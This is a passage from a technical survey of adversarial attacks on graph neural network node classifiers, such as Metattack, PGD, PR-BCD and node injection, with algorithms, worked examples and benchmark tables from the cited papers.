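Chen and colleagues' tests are more informative about well-connected targets because their limit of 20 links didn't grow with degree. FGA fooled the GCN on 45% of the 40 best-connected blogs in PolBlogs, and Nettack fooled it on only 10%. Nettack succeeded far more often on well-connected targets under the degree-based budget.

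### Cutting the graph down to the target's surroundings

Storing a gradient for every pair of nodes requires a matrix with N² entries, where N is the number of nodes. At four bytes per entry, the matrix takes about 1.5 gigabytes for PubMed's 19,717 papers and about 217 gigabytes for a network of 232,965 Reddit posts.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, pointed out that an attack on one node needs only a small part of the graph. Their method, SGA, uses the same linear formula as Nettack's surrogate and keeps only the target's two-hop neighbourhood, which is all that a two-layer model uses. It normalises using each node's degree in the full graph, so the target's scores are the same on the small graph as on the full one.

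A two-hop neighbourhood alone provides mostly edges to delete. To find edges to add, SGA considers only nodes of the class that the surrogate ranks second for the target. It keeps the nodes with the largest gradients, one for each change the budget allows. It then flips one edge per round, as FGA does. When it connects the target to an outside node, that node's neighbours come within two steps of the target, so SGA adds them to the subgraph before the next round.

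SGA also divides the class scores by five before applying softmax. Li and colleagues introduced this because a trained model is often so confident that its gradients almost vanish. If two classes' scores differ by 10, the lower-scoring class has a probability of about 0.00005, and dividing by five raises it to 0.12. This probably helps only where software would otherwise round a tiny probability to zero. SGA's loss is the difference between two log-probabilities, so softmax cancels from it, as it does from Nettack's, and dividing by five shrinks all the gradients equally without changing their order.

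The savings in time are large. For a direct attack, Li and colleagues estimated the speed-up over Nettack at roughly N / (d² + d), where d is the average degree. On Citeseer this gives 134, and they measured 120. The gap widens on larger graphs, as the average times per target show (they leave out the training of the surrogate):

| Dataset | Nodes | Nettack | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 1.15 s | 0.011 s |
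| PubMed | 19,717 | 39.5 s | 0.020 s |
| Reddit | 232,965 | Failed | 12.2 s |

The shortcuts barely reduce the attack's effectiveness. In a test on 1,000 random targets, with as many edge changes allowed as the target had edges and with the victim models retrained, the GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 83.5% to 2.1% under SGA and 2.4% under Nettack. GraphSAGE, the model of Hamilton and colleagues, lost less accuracy, falling from 82.0% to 25.8% under SGA. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features, which the attack didn't alter, separate from its neighbours' when it combines them.

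On Reddit, SGA cut the GCN's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.4%, which shows that the attack can be computed on a graph of this size. Carrying it out could still take many edge changes. The average Reddit node has about 100 neighbours, so a budget equal to its degree allows up to about 100 changes to produce one wrong label.

### Shortlisting nodes by their position

*GOttack* keeps Nettack's surrogate and loss but shortens the list of candidates differently. Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025) noticed that existing attacks often connected the target to nodes in similar positions in the graph. They describe a node's position by recording where it sits in each connected group of five nodes it belongs to. There are 73 possible places, called orbits. Orbits 15 and 18 are both at the end of a chain, three or four edges from another endpoint of the group.

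GOttack counts how often each node occupies each orbit. It does this once for the whole graph, which took 0.17 seconds on Cora. It then shortlists the nodes whose two most frequent orbits are 15 and 18, and scores only the edges between the target and these nodes. Across the datasets, the shortlist contains about 23% of the nodes.

Alom and colleagues attribute the pattern to distance, because nodes on the periphery of a homophilic graph tend to be far from the target and so are likely to belong to another class. Degree normalisation may also contribute, since nodes at the ends of chains tend to have few neighbours and a GCN gives more weight to low-degree neighbours.

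The pattern is strong in some graphs and absent in others. The table compares the share of nodes on the shortlist with the share of Nettack's first choices on the shortlist.

| Dataset | Share of all nodes | Share of Nettack's first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.0% | 77.0% |
| Citeseer | 22.0% | 51.6% |
| PolBlogs | 9.4% | 97.5% |
| PubMed | 20.1% | 25.0% |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Nettack chose these nodes only slightly more often than chance on PubMed, and slightly less often than chance on BlogCatalog, a network of blogs with low homophily. These two results suggest that an attacker should check whether the pattern holds on the target graph before relying on it, even though the paper's title calls the attack "universal".

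With one edge change per target, GOttack had the highest misclassification rate in seven of 15 combinations of dataset and model, and SGA had the highest in four. Alom and colleagues report overall rates of 52.08% for GOttack and 47.02% for Nettack, which are medians of the 15 results. SGA's mean rate is slightly higher than GOttack's, at 46.3% compared with 45.9%, and Nettack's is 44.8%.

It is also unclear why GOttack outperforms Nettack. With one change allowed on Cora, GOttack fooled the GCN on 41.5% of targets and Nettack on 34.1%. Both attacks score edges on the same surrogate, but GOttack searches a shorter list, so it can find a higher-scoring edge only if Nettack's degree test excluded that edge. The difference must come from the degree test, from how well the chosen edges transfer to the victim, or from chance.

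The evidence on speed is mixed as well. According to the abstract, GOttack takes about 55% of the time of its fastest competitor. In the paper's timings on BlogCatalog, GOttack took 512 seconds and Nettack took 917, which matches that ratio, but FGA took 223 seconds and SGA took 336. SGA was faster than GOttack on four of the five datasets, including PubMed, where it took 68 seconds and GOttack took 247.

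## Changing edges across the whole graph

An attacker who wants as many wrong labels as possible has to divide one budget of edge changes among thousands of nodes. It usually takes fewer changes to flip the predicted label of a node with few neighbours, as in the averaging example, so the attacker causes more errors by targeting those nodes. A changed edge can also affect several nodes at once. If the owner trains the model on the altered graph, the edge also affects the model's weights, and through them every prediction.

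Metattack, a poisoning attack, accounts for how edge changes affect the model's weights. Projected gradient descent and its large-scale version, PR-BCD, normally hold the weights fixed and optimise many edge changes together.

### Metattack

Zügner and Günnemann treat the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, which is a setting (such as the learning rate) that training doesn't adjust but that influences the trained model. Their attack runs as follows:

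1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph and use it to predict labels for the unlabelled nodes, since the attacker doesn't know the true ones.
2. Train a new surrogate from random weights on the current graph for T steps. The main experiments used 100.
3. Compute this surrogate's loss on the unlabelled nodes, using the predicted labels. Differentiate the loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix, including each entry's effect on training.
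4. Reverse the sign of the result for pairs that already have an edge, so that a high score always marks a damaging flip.
5. Flip the pair with the highest score, unless this would leave a node without edges or fail Nettack's degree test. In that case, take the next best pair.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget is spent.

The surrogate is the same two-layer linear GCN that Nettack uses. Step 3 is the new part. Each training step moves the weights by an amount that depends on the graph:

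θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α · ∇θ L_train(θₜ, A)

Here α is the learning rate. The final weights θ_T therefore depend on A through all T steps, and the derivative of the attacker's loss L has two parts:

dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA)

Zügner and Günnemann use the term meta-gradient for the sum of an edge's direct effect, with the weights held fixed, and its effect through training.

An invented model with a single weight w shows why the second part matters. A node's score is w times the sum of its own value and its neighbours' values, and a positive score means class A. Training starts at w = 0 and takes one step, which sets w to half the sum at the only labelled node, a member of class A with value 1 and no neighbours. This gives w = 0.5, so an unlabelled class-A node whose sum is 1 scores 0.5 and is classified correctly. The attacker then links the labelled node to a node with value −3. The sum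 at the labelled node falls to −2, training gives w = −1, and every unlabelled class-A node whose sum is 1 is misclassified, even though none of them is near the new edge. With the weights fixed, the derivative of their scores with respect to this edge is zero, so an attack that ignores training would never choose it.

Like FGA's gradients, the meta-gradient only estimates the effect of flipping a whole edge. Metattack also relies on predicted labels, a simplified model and a greedy search. Using predicted labels seems to weaken the attack very little. When Zügner and Günnemann used the true labels instead, the attack became stronger on PolBlogs but weaker on Cora-ML.

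Memory limits the attack to small graphs, because the attack has to store N² gradients plus the weights from every training step. Cora-ML requires about 7.9 million gradients and 2 million weights. PubMed requires 389 million gradients, while the stored weights are negligible. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit for an ordinary graphics card at roughly 20,000 nodes. They also tested two approximations that don't store the weight history. The first-order version drops the second part of the derivative, and A-Meta adds up the direct gradients from all training steps.

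The table gives the GCN's misclassification rate on unlabelled nodes after each attack changed 5% of the edges and the researchers retrained the model. Meta-Self is the algorithm described above, and Meta-Train uses the loss on the labelled nodes instead. DICE is a baseline that uses the true labels of all nodes to randomly delete edges within classes and add edges between them.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
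|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| First-order | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| A-Meta (both losses) | 20.7% | 28.6% | 19.8% |
| Meta-Train | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Meta-Self | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

The first-order version hardly raised the misclassification rate above that of the clean graph, so most of Metattack's strength comes from the derivative through training. Reducing the number of training steps, T, from 100 to 10 made Meta-Self more effective on Cora-ML, where the rate rose further to 29.7%, but less effective on the other two networks.

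The damage is moderate in absolute terms. On Cora-ML, changing 5% of the edges, or about 400 edges, raised the error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. That is about 200 extra errors, or one for every two changes. Changing 1% of the edges raised the rate only to 17.0%, while changing 10% raised it to 34.5%.

On Citeseer, changing 5% of the edges made the GCN less accurate than logistic regression on the node features alone. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the edges had been adding little accuracy before the attack. If the attacked GCN's accuracy was the 65.4% implied by the table, logistic regression must have scored higher than that. The clean GCN scored 71.5%, so the edges had been adding at most about six points.

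About 80% of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML added edges, and most of those edges connected nodes of different classes. DICE makes the same kind of change with better label information, but does far less damage. Zügner and Günnemann could not explain why the edges Metattack chose were so harmful.

The attack also weakens when the attacker sees less of the graph. When the attacker changed 10% of the edges but saw only 30% of the nodes, the misclassification rate on Cora-ML rose to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% when the attacker saw the whole graph. On Citeseer, the rate barely rose, from 28.5% to 28.7%.

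### Projected gradient descent on edge flips

A greedy attack never reconsiders a flip. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, avoided this by adjusting all the flips together. They give every pair of nodes a number s between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the pair alone and 1 flips it. In between, the model works with a fraction of an edge. The attack, usually called PGD, repeats two operations:

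1. Take a gradient step that changes all the numbers in the direction that increases the victim's errors.
2. Project the result back onto the budget Δ. If the numbers add up to too much, subtract the same amount μ from each and cut off anything below 0 or above 1:

sᵢ = min(1, max(0, aᵢ − μ)), with μ chosen so that Σ sᵢ = Δ

Here aᵢ is the value after the gradient step. A simple bisection finds μ, because the sum can only fall as μ grows.

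Suppose the budget is two flips and the gradient step leaves four candidates at 1.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting μ = 0.25 and clipping the results to between 0 and 1 gives 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 2. The last candidate is now at 0, but a later gradient step could raise it again.

Real edges can't be fractional, so the attack finishes by treating the numbers as probabilities. It draws 20 random sets of flips, discards those that exceed the budget, and keeps the most damaging of the rest. In the example, every draw flips the first candidate, about 55% of draws flip two candidates in total, and about 23% exceed the budget. The chosen graph may do less damage than the fractional one that the attack optimised.

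PGD needs the victim model's weights, so Jin and colleagues list it as a white-box attack and Metattack as grey-box. With the GCN's weights fixed, PGD raised its misclassification rate on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0% by changing 5% of the edges. A greedy gradient attack raised the rate to 25.2%.

The damage may not persist after retraining. In *Surrogate as Teacher*, Peng and Xu (2026) ran PGD with the same budget and then trained the victim model from scratch on the altered graph. The table shows their Cora results beside those of Xu and colleagues. The two groups used different training sets, so only comparisons within a column are reliable.

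| Attack on Cora, 5% of edges | Misclassified, weights fixed (Xu and colleagues) | Misclassified, retrained (Peng and Xu) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 17.3% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 17.6% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 28.0% | 16.3% |
| PGD, Carlini-Wagner loss | 27.8% | 19.5% |
| Metattack (Meta-Self) | 22.7% | 24.8% |

PGD with cross-entropy was the strongest attack on fixed weights, but a GCN retrained on the graph it altered was slightly more accurate than one trained on the clean graph. Metattack was weaker than PGD on fixed weights but stronger after retraining. Retraining made little difference to the single-node attacks that Ngo and colleagues tested, but it can reverse the ranking of attacks on overall accuracy.

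Xu and colleagues also built a version for models that the owner retrains. It alternates between 20 training steps for the model and one PGD step for the attack. On Cora, its misclassification rate was 30.8%, against 29.6% for Metattack. On Citeseer, Metattack's rate was very slightly higher. Xu and colleagues caution that the retrained weights in this test may have been poor, which would have added errors beyond those caused by the attack.

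### PR-BCD

PGD stores a number and a gradient for every pair of nodes. On PubMed, the whole attack needs around 20 gigabytes of memory. A single matrix with an entry for every pair would take 115 gigabytes for OGB-arXiv and 24 terabytes for Products, a network of 2.4 million products.

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, got round this by working on a small random sample of pairs at a time. Their attack is called PR-BCD, for projected randomised block coordinate descent:

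1. Draw a block of b random pairs and set their flip values to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these values only, then project onto the budget as in PGD.
3. Keep the pairs whose values are above zero and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half are above zero, keep only the larger ones, so that half the block is always new.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the values that remain.
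5. Draw a real set of flips from the final values.

The attack needs memory proportional to the block size b, in addition to what the victim model uses, regardless of the number of nodes. The block has to be larger than the budget, so in practice memory grows with the number of edges the attacker may change.

PR-BCD never examines most of the possible edges. The Products graph has about 2.9 trillion pairs of nodes, so with a block of ten million pairs, replaced completely 50 times, the attack would examine about one pair in 6,000. This can still work because the attacker doesn't need the single best edge. If one pair in a thousand is nearly as damaging as the best, a block of ten million contains about 10,000 such pairs.

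In the experiments, block size made little difference on small graphs. On larger graphs, small blocks weakened the attack, but running it for longer partly compensated. On Cora-ML with 10% of the edges changed, PR-BCD lowered the GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and PGD lowered it to 66.2%. GR-BCD, a greedy version that permanently flips the best edges in each block, lowered it the most, to 62.2%.

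Products is the largest graph on which Geisler and colleagues attacked overall accuracy. Changing about 2% of its edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a model that ignores edges. Judging by the size of the stored graph, that is more than a million edges. An attack of this size is useful for measuring how fragile a model is, but a real attacker would need control over a large part of the network to carry it out.

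The figure of 111 million nodes, for a citation network called Papers100M, refers to attacks on one node at a time. The attacked model was PPRGo, which replaces repeated message passing with a single weighted sum over a shortlist of influential nodes. With a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, about 90% of these attacks succeeded. PR-BCD also outperformed SGA as a single-node attack on OGB-arXiv. With the same budget and fixed weights, it fooled the GCN on 92% of targets, compared with 58% for SGA. Part of this gap comes from PR-BCD's access to the GCN's own gradients, whereas SGA planned its changes on a linear surrogate.

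None of these attacks is guaranteed to find the best set of flips, so a model's accuracy under PR-BCD is only an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst attack. PR-BCD also needs a victim with usable gradients, unlike the evolutionary search of Akhondzadeh and colleagues. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) uses PR-BCD for poisoning by combining it with Metattack's idea of differentiating through training, which makes that idea workable on larger graphs.

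### Losses that waste the budget

When an attack has only one target, almost any loss that rises as the margin falls will work. With many targets, the loss also determines which nodes the attack focuses on. Geisler and colleagues often saw the cross-entropy loss rise during an attack on a large graph while accuracy stayed the same, because the attack was using its budget on nodes that the model already misclassified.

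The reason is the gradient of the loss. Cross-entropy for a node is −ln p, where p is the probability of the true class. Its gradient with respect to the true class's score has magnitude 1 − p, which is largest when p is close to zero and the node is already misclassified. The Carlini-Wagner loss, borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, has zero gradient for misclassified nodes but an equally large gradient for all the others, including those classified too confidently to flip.

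Geisler and colleagues proposed two alternative losses. Masked cross-entropy is cross-entropy restricted to correctly classified nodes. The tanh margin takes the highest score among the wrong classes, subtracts the true class's score, and passes the result through tanh, which flattens out at both ends. The table shows how much weight each loss gives to three invented nodes in a two-class problem. Only the proportions within a row matter.

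| Loss | Already wrong (p = 0.05) | Barely right (p = 0.55) | Safely right (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

On PubMed, a greedy gradient attack lowered the GCN's accuracy about twice as much with masked cross-entropy as with ordinary cross-entropy, but switching to the masked loss hardly helped PGD. Masked cross-entropy gives a node no gradient once it is misclassified, while PGD's projection keeps subtracting μ from the edges that caused the misclassification. Those edge values shrink until the node is classified correctly again, and the cycle repeats. The tanh margin avoids this because its gradient stays large just past the decision boundary. At p = 0.45 the gradient is still 0.96, so the attack moves the node well past the boundary before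 shifting to others.

The choice of loss matters most when the budget is small compared with the number of nodes. When Xu and colleagues attacked models with fixed weights on Cora, they allowed about one change for every ten papers, and cross-entropy and Carlini-Wagner did almost equally well. An owner who tests a model on a large graph with plain cross-entropy could easily conclude that the model is robust when the attack was inefficient.

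### Newer grey-box poisoning

Later poisoning attacks mostly keep Metattack's loop and change the loss or the surrogate. GraD, from 2023, replaces the loss −ln p with −p. Its pull on each node is p(1 − p), which is 0.05, 0.25 and 0.05 for the three nodes in the table, so it concentrates on the uncertain one.

Peng and Xu's attack, MetaDist, changes the labels as well. Metattack assigns each unlabelled node one predicted class at the start and never revises it, so a mistake by the surrogate stays in place for the whole attack. MetaDist has two surrogates. A "teacher", first trained on the clean graph, supplies a probability for every class. A "student" trains on the altered graph in each round. The attack chooses the edge flip that should drive their predictions furthest apart, measured by the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence:

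Σ q · ln(q / p), summed over the classes

Here q is the student's probability for a class and p is the teacher's. After each round of student training, the teacher takes one small training step using the student's gradient, so it adapts to the altered graph without becoming a copy of the student.

The table shows accuracy after each attack changed 5% of the edges. All the attacks used a GCN to choose which edges to change. The second victim model is a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

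| Dataset and victim | No attack | Metattack | GraD | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 82.8% | 75.2% | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| Cora, GAT | 84.4% | 80.6% | 79.7% | 78.6% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 72.1% | 68.3% | 60.5% | 57.6% |
| Citeseer, GAT | 73.3% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 66.6% |
| PolBlogs, GCN | 95.2% | 77.6% | 74.4% | 68.1% |
| PolBlogs, GAT | 95.4% | 88.2% | 85.4% | 75.6% |

Against the GCN on Cora, MetaDist causes about 1.4 extra errors per changed edge, about twice as many as Metattack in the same test. But the GCN results assume that the attacker guessed the victim's architecture correctly. Against the GAT, MetaDist lowers accuracy by only 5.8 points on Cora and 6.7 on Citeseer, compared with 15.5 and 14.6 against the GCN. Peng and Xu describe the transfer as excellent, which seems generous. They also ran the comparison with rival attacks themselves, although they used the original code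 and the settings recommended in each paper.

Most of the gain comes from the loss function. With the ordinary Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of the reverse one, accuracy on Citeseer fell only to 67.4%. Without the adapting teacher, it fell to 61.5%. On Cora, the teacher made a difference of barely a point, which is within the spread between training runs.

Peng and Xu attribute the reverse divergence's advantage partly to its larger gradients, which were more than ten times GraD's. Size alone can't explain it, because multiplying every gradient by ten leaves the highest-scoring edge the same. A better explanation may be how the pull varies between nodes. If the teacher gives each of the three nodes a probability of 0.95, the reverse divergence pulls with 0.28, 0.68 and 0, and the pull peaks near 0.36, on nodes that have just flipped. An attack with this loss should keep pushing those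 nodes deeper into the wrong class. Consistent with this, nodes misclassified after GraD mostly had a confidence between 0.4 and 0.7, while those misclassified after MetaDist often had a confidence close to 1. Confident errors are less likely to disappear when the owner retrains with a different random start.

### Closed-form and spectral attacks

All of these attacks search step by step. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) derives a formula for an optimal attack, but that attack changes node features and leaves the edges alone. In a linear GCN with two layers, a feature change ΔX moves the class scores by Â² · ΔX · W, where W is the product of the two weight matrices. The attacker chooses ΔX, within a size limit, to make this movement as large as possible.

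The best plan is to change each node's features in proportion to √(dᵢ + 1), where dᵢ is the degree of node i. This works because multiplying the pattern of values √(dᵢ + 1) by Â leaves it unchanged, and no pattern of the same size comes out larger. Every node's features should move in the same direction, the one that W amplifies most. The attack, SepAttack, needs the weights to find this direction but no gradients.

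The formula makes the attack fast, though not always the strongest. A single-target version, making five feature changes on Cora, succeeded on 23.0% of targets and took about 5 milliseconds per target. Nettack, making the same kind of change, succeeded on 19.5% and took about 350 milliseconds. Over the whole graph, SepAttack lowered accuracy on Cora-ML by 57.4 points, while a feature version of PGD lowered it by 76.2. On PubMed the drops were 43.7 and 64.1 points. The formula maximises how far the scores move, which, like cross-entropy, is different from the number of labels that flip.

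Mafi and colleagues leave finding an equivalent formula for edges as an open problem. Flipping an edge alters Â itself, so the scores no longer change in proportion to the attacker's input. Existing spectral attacks on edges still search iteratively. For example, SPAC, from 2022, uses projected gradient descent to move the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian (a matrix built from the edges and degrees) as far as possible from their original values.

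## Controlling existing nodes and adding new ones

In most edge attacks, the attacker can link two strangers' accounts or cut the link between two friends. Few real attackers can do either. But someone who has hijacked an account can edit its profile, and almost anyone can register new accounts.

### Editing one node near the target

*Single-Node Attack for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues, 2020) describes a white-box evasion attack in which the attacker controls one existing node, other than the target, and changes no edges. In the basic version, this node is a random one near the target. The attacker computes how the target's loss depends on the node's features and changes those features in the most damaging direction, repeating this for up to 20 steps.

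On Cora the attacker may alter at most 1% of a node's 1,433 word features, or 14 words, while the average paper contains only about 19 of those words. On Citeseer the same 1% limit allows 37 changes, and the average paper contains about 33 of the listed words. Finkelshtein and colleagues nevertheless call such changes slight. The attack usually needs fewer changes than the limit allows.

The table gives a GCN's test accuracy on PubMed under several versions of the attack.

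| What the attacker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.5% |
| Sets the features of one random nearby node to zero | 77.8% |
| Edits one random node that isn't a direct neighbour | 75.5% |
| Edits one random nearby node | 74.3% |
| Edits one nearby node chosen by its position | 66.0% |
| Edits five random nearby nodes | 59.7% |
| Edits the target's own features | 46.3% |
| Changes one edge of a random node | 65.1% |
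| Changes the most damaging single edge in the graph | 15.3% |
| Injects one new node with one edge to the target | 10.1% |

An attacker who controls a random node lowers the model's score by about four points, while blanking that node's features lowers it by less than one. Most of the harm therefore comes from what the attacker writes into the node rather than from the information the model loses.

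Choosing the node to control well triples the damage. Finkelshtein and colleagues tried two ways of choosing it, one based on the victim's gradients and the other only on positions in the graph. The position-based choice worked better on every dataset except a network of Twitter users. They suggest this is because a single gradient step isn't enough to distinguish between several harmful candidates. They call the position-based choice black-box, although the feature edits that follow it still use the victim's gradients.

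A node's position matters so much because it determines the weight a GCN gives the node's features. In a two-layer linear GCN whose target has three neighbours, a neighbour connected only to the target has a weight of 0.27. A neighbour with nine edges has a weight of 0.06 if it shares no neighbours with the target. The same feature edit therefore has almost five times as much effect on the target when made to the first node as when made to the second.

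Other models are vulnerable too. On Cora, GraphSAGE's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 70.7% with a random node and to 57.5% with one chosen by position. On Citeseer, it fell from 66.0% to 44.7% and 29.8%, respectively. Citeseer papers have fewer neighbours on average than Cora papers (2.7 against 3.9), so each neighbour counts for more.

Forcing the model to give a target a chosen label is much harder than causing any error. When Finkelshtein and colleagues tried this on a GCN by slightly changing one random node, they succeeded for 9% of targets on Cora, 22% on Citeseer and 13% on PubMed. Choosing the node by its position in the graph raised the rates to 17%, 31% and 17%. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results when it says that an attacker can force a chosen label on any target by slightly changing one arbitrary node.

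### Reaching only a few ordinary nodes

An attacker who wants to cause many errors would like to control the best-connected accounts, but those accounts, such as celebrities', are hard to hack. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) includes this constraint in its threat model. The attacker controls at most 1% of the nodes, which is 27 papers on Cora, and none of them may be among the 10% with the most edges (30% in a stricter test). The attacker sees the graph but not the model's weights or predictions, and adds the same fixed vector to the features of every controlled node, so the only choice left is which nodes to control.

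The graph alone gives a good guide to which nodes have influence. Imagine that a walker starts at every node and takes L steps, and that each step goes to a random neighbour or stays put, all with equal probability. If M holds the probabilities for one step, then Mᴸ holds them for L steps, and the importance of node i is:

Iᵢ = Σⱼ [Mᴸ]ⱼᵢ

This is the expected number of walkers that finish at i. Ma and colleagues proved that, for a GCN that takes unweighted means, this number is proportional to the expected first-order change in the total loss when the attacker perturbs node i. The proof needs simplifying assumptions, notably that the ReLU units switch on independently and with equal probability. In practice the number of steps need not match the number of layers, and they used four steps to attack both a two-layer GCN and other models with seven layers.

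Selecting the nodes with the highest scores raised the loss almost in proportion to the strength of the perturbation, as the theory predicts, but accuracy soon stopped falling. Important nodes tend to lie close together, so several of them continue to perturb the same neighbours long after the predicted labels have changed. Geisler and colleagues saw a similar gap between loss and accuracy in edge attacks, where the budget went to nodes that the model already misclassified.

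Their remedy, GC-RWCS, selects the nodes one at a time:

1. For each node j, mark the 30 nodes with the most influence on j.
2. Select the permitted node that has the most marks.
3. Delete all marks belonging to the nodes it influences, on the assumption that the model now misclassifies them.
4. Rule out the selected node's direct neighbours.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget is spent.

With the top 10% off limits, this lowered a GCN's accuracy on Citeseer from 75.1% to 65.1%, while random selection lowered it to 71.3%. On Cora it was slightly less effective than choosing the best-connected nodes still allowed, leaving accuracy at 78.5% rather than 78.2%. The effect was much larger on JK-Net, a seven-layer model that combines the outputs of all its layers. The accuracy of one version fell from 86.2% to 52.7% on Cora. If accuracy fell equally across the whole graph, attacking 27 papers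 would cause about 900 extra errors.

The test favours the attacker in two ways. First, Ma and colleagues built the perturbation from the victim model's gradients, averaged over all nodes, to stand in for an attacker's knowledge of the subject. Second, the perturbation changes 2% of the features by a full unit each. On Cora that is 28 features, more than the number of words recorded for an average paper. If the features are zeros and ones, some entries end up at 2 or −1, values that no real paper has.

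### Choosing nodes as in influence maximisation

Marketers face a related problem when they give free samples to a few people and hope that word spreads. In the standard model, a person adopts a product once enough of their contacts have done so, and influence maximisation is the task of choosing the initial group. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, showed that the attack on a GCN has almost the same form. Under the same assumption about the ReLU units, the model misclassifies node j when:

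Σ Bⱼᵢ > θⱼ, summed over the controlled nodes i

Here B is the random-walk matrix Mᴸ and θⱼ is the node's threshold. The threshold equals the node's margin, measured in raw scores, divided by how strongly the perturbation pushes towards the competing class. A node is hard to flip if its margin is large or if the perturbation hardly affects the two classes involved.

The attacker doesn't know the thresholds. Even with known thresholds, finding the best set of nodes is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Ma and colleagues therefore treated the thresholds as random. If they are spread evenly up to some value a, the attacker should maximise:

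Σⱼ min( Σ Bⱼᵢ , a )

Influence over a node beyond the cap a doesn't count. Suppose controlling node P gives an influence of 0.5 over each of two targets, Q gives 0.4 over each of the same two, and R gives 0.35 over a third. An attacker who can control two nodes and adds up raw influence picks P and Q. With a cap of 0.3, Q adds nothing once P is chosen, so the attacker picks P and R. If every threshold is 0.3, controlling P and R flips three labels, compared with two for P and Q. The plain importance score is the special case without a cap.

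Greedy selection is also guaranteed here to reach at least a fixed fraction of the best possible value, provided that higher positive thresholds are never more likely than lower ones. To check this condition, Ma and colleagues trained 1,000 GCNs on Cora and found that it roughly held for most of the nodes they examined. The guarantee covers the expected number of errors under the assumed thresholds, which may differ from the number a particular model makes.

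The table gives test accuracy in the second paper, with the top 10% of nodes off limits.

| Selection rule | Cora, GCN | Cora, JK-Net | PubMed, GCN | PubMed, JK-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.5% | 85.9% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Random | 77.6% | 70.5% | 79.1% | 74.7% |
| Highest permitted degree | 73.4% | 63.9% | 73.2% | 61.2% |
| Importance score | 75.7% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| GC-RWCS | 70.0% | 57.6% | 70.4% | 56.7% |
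| Influence, uniform thresholds | 68.8% | 56.5% | 69.5% | 55.6% |
| Influence, normal thresholds | 69.1% | 56.9% | 67.5% | 54.0% |

Choosing nodes by the plain importance score did less damage than choosing the best-connected permitted nodes, and against JK-Net on Cora it did less damage than choosing at random. The influence-based rules improved on GC-RWCS by one to three points in these tests.

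The feature edit may matter more than these differences between rules for choosing nodes. Under GC-RWCS, the GCN's accuracy on Cora was 78.5% in the first paper and 70.0% in the second, with the same limits on nodes. The second paper built its perturbation from 20 GCNs trained separately from the victim, so the attacker did more damage with less access. An owner who tests for this kind of attack should vary the perturbation as well as the choice of nodes.

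### What an injected node adds

An attacker who registers a new account decides everything about it. In matrix form, injection leaves A and X untouched and adds rows and columns around them:

A′ = [ A, E ; Eᵀ, O ] and X′ = [ X ; X_in ]

The attacker chooses the edges between existing and new nodes (E), the edges among the new nodes (O), and the new nodes' features (X_in).

An attacker has to choose a new node's features and edges together, because the effect of each depends on the other. In the averaging example, a new node with a strongly negative score pushes a target of class A toward misclassification, but makes the model more certain about a target of class B.

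A new node also has the advantage, rare among existing nodes, that its only neighbour is the target. In the two-layer version of the averaging example, a direct edge to an existing node scoring −1.6 lowered the target's final mean only from 0.47 to 0.23, because that node's other neighbours had already pulled its value up. A new node with the same score has a value of −0.7 after the first round and lowers the target's final mean to 0.05. A new node scoring −2.0 flips the label.

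Degree normalisation helps the attacker again, since a neighbour with a single edge gets the largest possible weight. These effects fit the PubMed results of Finkelshtein and colleagues, where injecting one node with one edge did more damage than changing the most damaging single edge in the graph. The comparison may not be fair, though, because the appendix that reports the injection result gives no limit on the new node's features.

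### The feature range as part of the budget

The target with 20 neighbours shows how much that limit matters. Its own score and its neighbours' scores add up to 10.2, so the new neighbours' scores must add up to less than −10.2 to change the label. Seven nodes at −1.6 are enough, and so is one node at −11, which lowers the mean from 0.49 to −0.04 with a single edge. A single node limited to −1.6 lowers the mean only to 0.39, which leaves the label unchanged.

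In this example, the number of edges times the size of each new score must exceed 10.2. Doubling the permitted range of scores roughly halves the number of edges needed. A "one node, one edge" attack can therefore be weak or very strong, depending on the node's features.

Limiting each feature separately may not prevent extreme scores. Suppose each word typical of class B lowers a paper's score by 0.1. A fake paper with 16 such words scores −1.6, and one with 110 scores −11. Every feature in both papers is an ordinary 0 or 1. The second paper is unusual only in having nearly six times as many words as the average Cora paper.

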